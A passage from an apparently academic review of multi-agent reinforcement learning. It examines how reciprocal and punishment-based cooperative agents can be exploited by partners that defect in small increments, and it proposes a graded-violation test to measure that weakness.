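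Raising T makes the agent easier to exploit, but lowering it causes false alarms. Suppose a harmless partner plays in an unfamiliar style, and each of the agent's estimates is off by about 0.1 points in a random direction. Over 10,000 moves, the errors have about a one in three chance of pushing the balance past 10 at some point. The simulations also take a lot of computing. *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (2026) takes a related approach to reciprocity, in which the agent models its opponent but keeps its own rewards unchanged.

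When Lerer and Peysakhovich trained a new selfish learner against a fixed copy of their agent, the learner came to cooperate, whereas a learner trained against an unconditional cooperator learned to steal. This is good evidence that the threat of retaliation deters wholesale defection, but it does not show whether the learner still defected up to the small amount that the agent tolerates.

### Consequentialist conditional cooperation

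An agent often cannot see what its partner does. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Consequentialist conditional cooperation in social dilemmas with imperfect information*, therefore built an agent that watches only its own average reward. Let C be its average when both players cooperate and D its average when it cooperates and its partner defects. The agent cooperates as long as its average so far is above

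(1 − α)C + αD,

and defects otherwise. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how lenient it is.

One of their tests was a fishing game. Fish appear on one side of a lake and mature as they swim to the other. A young fish is worth 1 point and a mature one 3, so each player should leave the young fish to mature for the other, but neither can see across the lake. With α at 0.05, the agent kept cooperating with cooperators and soon stopped cooperating with defectors.

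A partner can safely reduce this agent's payoff by up to α(C − D) in every period, indefinitely. Suppose C is 10, D is 2 and α is 0.05. The agent then tolerates any average above 9.6, so its partner can take nearly 0.4 points a period, which adds up to nearly 400 points over 1,000 periods and 4,000 over 10,000. Approximate Markov tit-for-tat has a fixed allowance for the whole game, but this agent's allowance grows with the length of the game. It also grows faster than the slack in Radner's review strategies, which covers only bad luck.

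The partner can save its allowance for the end of the game, as it can under a review strategy. The agent's average is 10 after 950 periods of honest cooperation, and almost 50 periods of complete defection then lower it to 9.6.

The working version of the method adds a further allowance for luck. It replaces C with the 10th percentile of results from simulated cooperative games, which gives a dishonest partner still more room to cheat.

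The agent does not take into account who did something or why, so excuses do not affect its response. This should make it resistant to deniable violations, but it may punish an honest partner for a run of bad luck. It also cannot respond until the harm occurs, a danger Peysakhovich and Lerer show with two versions of the video game Pong. In the first, a player that scores gains 1 point and the other loses 2. In the second, the other loses 20 points, but only one time in ten. The average harm is the same, yet in the second version a challenger has a 59 per cent chance of scoring five times before any harm appears.

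In the first version, the agent's partner earned 3.3 points more by cooperating than by defecting. In the second, the partner earned 5.7 points more by defecting, over games of 1,000 steps. With approximate Markov tit-for-tat, which evaluates each move by its expected effect, the partner earned more by cooperating in both versions, by 2.6 points in the first and 2.5 in the second.

People make a similar mistake. Peysakhovich and Lerer describe an experiment in which one person chose between a die that usually split money fairly and one that usually did not. People judging the choice relied heavily on how the die landed, although the chooser controlled only which die to roll. A challenger whose violations rarely cause visible harm might therefore do well against people too.

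### Punishment in proportion to severity

In *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (Tang, Kong and colleagues, 2026), agents can fine one another, but an agent that imposes a fine gives up some of its own payoff. Each agent first trains a network that divides a total probability of 1 among the others' possible actions, giving more to those that would hurt the agent more. An action counts as a defection if it receives more than an equal share. The fine is largest for the most harmful action and proportionally smaller for the others.

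In one test, players could contribute 1, 0.2, 0.1 or nothing to a common fund. The agents fined a player who gave nothing the full amount, one who gave 0.1 about 79 per cent of it, and one who gave 0.2 about 70 per cent. They did not fine full contributors. The fines increased with the size of the shortfall, but the smallest shortfall tested was 80 per cent of a full contribution, so it is unknown whether the agents would have fined a player who gave 0.98.

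The rule for recognising defections leaves a gap that such a player might use. Suppose the network assigns four actions probabilities of 50, 30, 15 and 5 per cent. The agent fines the first two because they exceed an equal share of 25 per cent, but it ignores the third, even though that action does more harm than the fourth. Ignored actions don't accumulate, so a partner can repeat the third one indefinitely. The gap can also widen when worse actions become available, because they leave less probability for mild ones.

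The method did well in four simulated environments with two to twelve agents. In Coins, the agents learned to leave each other's coins alone faster than with any of the rival methods, and together earned 24.6 points. When Tang and colleagues replaced the trained network with a random one, the agents earned 0.01. In an environment where some agents could pick forbidden berries and permanently spoil the harvest for everyone, the agents earned 439 points with the trained network and 61 with the random one, so the method clearly depended on recognising defections. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that all these environments were fairly simple.

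The agents also punish less often when punishment does not work. They compare the rate of defection in successive periods, and each period in which it does not fall counts against further punishment. This avoids wasting punishment on opponents that never learn, but it also rewards persistent defection. An opponent that defects at a constant rate is certain to be punished for three periods. The chance then falls to a half in the fourth, a third in the fifth and a tenth by the twelfth. The same happens for an opponent that slowly defects more often, since its rate never falls. The adaptive rule hardly changed the results when all the agents used the method, because they learned to avoid punishment anyway.

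Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) avoid punishment by having agents commit in advance to share their rewards. Suppose each player in Axelrod's game hands 40 per cent of its points to the other. A player who defects against a cooperator keeps only 3 of its 5 points, which is what it would have earned by cooperating. If each hands over slightly more than 40 per cent, cooperation is always better, even in a single round that nobody observes. A challenger has no threshold to look for, because no violation leaves it better off. But someone has to enforce the contract, and a challenger could under-report its earnings a little at a time.

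### A graded-violation test

An experimenter could measure the weakness directly by increasing the size of violations in small steps and recording how much the agent loses before it responds. This requires a game that allows violations of different sizes, such as Lin and colleagues' game, where a player can give any amount from 0 to 1, or Piche and colleagues' game, where an agent can claim any number of coins. *Coopetition-Gym v1* (2026), a collection of test environments, includes one in which six agents share a resource and sanctions grow as defection continues.

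The test should record the agent's loss as well as the size of the violation, because the two can differ greatly. In the coin-splitting game, a player with the losing hand should claim nothing. If it claims one coin while the other player claims all ten, it gains less than 1 point and the other player loses about 9.

The experimenter would first have the agent play many games with an honest partner to measure how much its cooperation normally varies. A scripted challenger would then violate the arrangement by 1 per cent in the first round, 2 per cent in the second and so on, where 100 per cent is complete defection. The agent would count as having responded once its cooperation fell clearly below the normal range. In a second set of games, the challenger would jump straight to 20 per cent and stay there. The table shows how much an agent would lose under each of four simple rules, including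 the loss from the violation that triggers the response. A loss of 100 equals one round of complete defection.

| The agent responds when | Loss with small steps | Loss with a sudden jump |
|---|---|---|
| One violation reaches 20 | 210 | 20 |
| A violation is at least 5 larger than the last | 5,050 after 100 rounds, with no response | 20 |
| The total exceeds 50 | 55 | 60 |
| The average exceeds 5, after 100 honest rounds | 703 | 680 |

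The first two agents look equally strict in the sudden test, but one loses more than ten times as much to small steps and the other never responds to them. The third agent keeps a running account, so small steps gain the challenger nothing. The fourth responds slowly in both tests because the honest rounds earned its partner a large allowance. An experimenter should therefore also vary how long the challenger behaves well before the challenge begins.

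Yao and colleagues tested something close to the sudden version with one of their language-model agents. Each player chose a quantity, and the cooperative choice was 3.75. They made the opponent jump to 5.625, the most profitable single deviation. The agent immediately raised its own quantity to 5, and returned to 3.75 when the opponent made amends by dropping to 2.5. If the opponent had instead gone up by 0.1 a round and the agent had responded only at 5.625, the agent would have lost about 71 units of profit by then, compared with 7 from the sudden jump.

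A low loss is not a good result if the agent also punishes honest partners, as the trigger strategy in Coins did. The experimenter should add accidents to an honest partner's behaviour and report how often the agent responds to them. The games should also continue after the response to show whether the challenger ends up better off than an honest partner, since an agent that notices every slice but punishes too lightly would still be a good target.

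Further runs could test several of the properties that are so far supported only by argument. Clearing the agent's memory between games would show how much a challenger gains from a reset, and testing separately trained agents would show whether what a challenger discovers about one agent also applies to others. A fixed script may miss the best strategy, so the experimenter could also train a challenger, limited to small steps, against the frozen agent. Having human volunteers play against the same scripts for money would allow a direct comparison between learned agents and people.
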